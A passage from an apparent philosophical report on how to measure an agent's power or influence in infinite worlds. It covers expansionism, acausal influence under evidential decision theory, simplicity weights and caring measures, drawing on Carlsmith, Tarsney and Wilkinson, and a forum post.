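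To allow for uncertainty, Frank Arntzenius uses the expected value at each location. An act with a 50% chance of adding 2 everywhere then counts as adding 1 everywhere. This works only if the possible outcomes share the same locations. There is no natural way to match places in a small universe that lasts forever with places in an infinite universe that lasts a day. Even a 1% chance of a universe that we can't match to the others can leave two acts unranked. djbinder points out that expansionism also assumes the causal structure of special relativity, which our universe seems to have but others might not.

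### Influence with and without causation

How often these problems arise depends on whether an agent's acts ever affect infinitely many places. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could happen. The first is causal influence, which probably requires new physics, because the speed of light and the growth of entropy seem to keep any act's effects finite. For example, an agent might need to create universes that never end.

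For ordinary acts with finite effects, the sum of differences is enough. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many ways of extending total welfare to infinite worlds agree on this, so if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. They add that our acts would have infinite predictable effects in some improbable but possible physical scenarios, and that these cases remain unsolved.

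The only physical assumption that acausal influence needs is an infinite universe of the kind that many cosmologists take seriously, but it also needs a contested theory of decision. In such a universe, infinitely many people very much like you may face choices very much like yours. Suppose you can spend $5,000 on a donation that saves a life or on a family holiday. If you donate, that is strong evidence that the others do too. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you could expect to be true if you learned you had done it. On this theory, your donation counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. A causal theorist such as Lewis would count only the one life and the one holiday.

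If we accept acausal influence as power, almost every act has infinite good and bad effects, and adding up the differences gives no definite answer. It can help to add up the effects within a region and then expand it. If the donors are spread fairly evenly and each person they save is within some fixed distance of them, a large region contains about as many saved lives as lost holidays. Since a life is worth more than a holiday, the net gain keeps growing as the region expands. It would grow faster for an agent whose donations save two lives instead of one, so we could compare the two agents by the density of their effects.

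It is less clear that any one donor should get the credit. Each of the infinitely many donors could claim the same lives, so their scores would not add up to what they achieve together. Your choice is also evidence about theirs, just as theirs would be about yours. Under the other definitions in this report, an agent doesn't become more powerful merely because someone far away happens to think the same way.

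### Weighting worlds by simplicity or by how much one cares

Another way to get finite totals is to give some people or places less weight than others. Carlsmith discusses a version of utilitarianism with simplicity weights, which counts a person for more if a shorter program can pick out their location. If people's welfare has an upper and a lower limit, the weighted total is finite even in an infinite world. If welfare can grow as quickly as the weights shrink, the total can still be infinite, and then making everyone a million times better off doesn't change it.

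The weights also make an agent's influence depend on where it acts. Suppose people live in rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Raising the welfare of the first thousand people by 1 adds almost 1 to the weighted total. Raising the next thousand by the same amount adds less than 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Weights based on program length would fall less steeply, but distant rooms would still generally count for very little, as distant cells on the endless track do.

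Carlsmith objects that such weights would justify terrible trades. With the weights above, one person at +1 in the first room balances infinitely many people at −1 in all the others. Moving happy people from high-numbered rooms to low-numbered ones would also count as a great improvement, even if only four people existed. As with universal intelligence, the result depends partly on which universal Turing machine we use to measure simplicity.

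The forum post *PSA* contrasts these supposedly objective weights with a "caring measure", which weights each world by how much someone cares about what happens there. This removes the need to defend one machine as the right one. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's trades can care about the people in distant rooms more than a simplicity weight would allow. The post describes the idea as rather unmotivated, since what is probable, or what exists, shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences.

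Under a caring measure, an agent's power depends on whose measure is used. Suppose one agent can improve life in world A, and another can improve life equally in world B. Someone who gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4 will rank the first agent as more powerful. Someone who agrees with them on all the facts but has the opposite weights will rank the second as more powerful.

For branches within one quantum universe, the Deutsch–Wallace argument is meant to remove this freedom by showing that a rational agent must care about branches in proportion to their weight. No comparable argument covers separate universes. Simplicity weights could in principle cover both cases with a single rule. A commenter on *PSA* notes that, given enough observations from our universe, these weights would lead to correct predictions of further observations, without the laws of physics as a separate input.

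The post's author prefers not to use weights. Inspired by the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, the author proposes adding up everything that matters in all possible realities, using infinite numbers for which infinity plus 1 is greater than infinity. The author admits that the result would depend on the order of addition, and speculates that the only principled order might be one supplied by a universal Turing machine. That would bring back some form of simplicity weights, along with the need to choose a machine.
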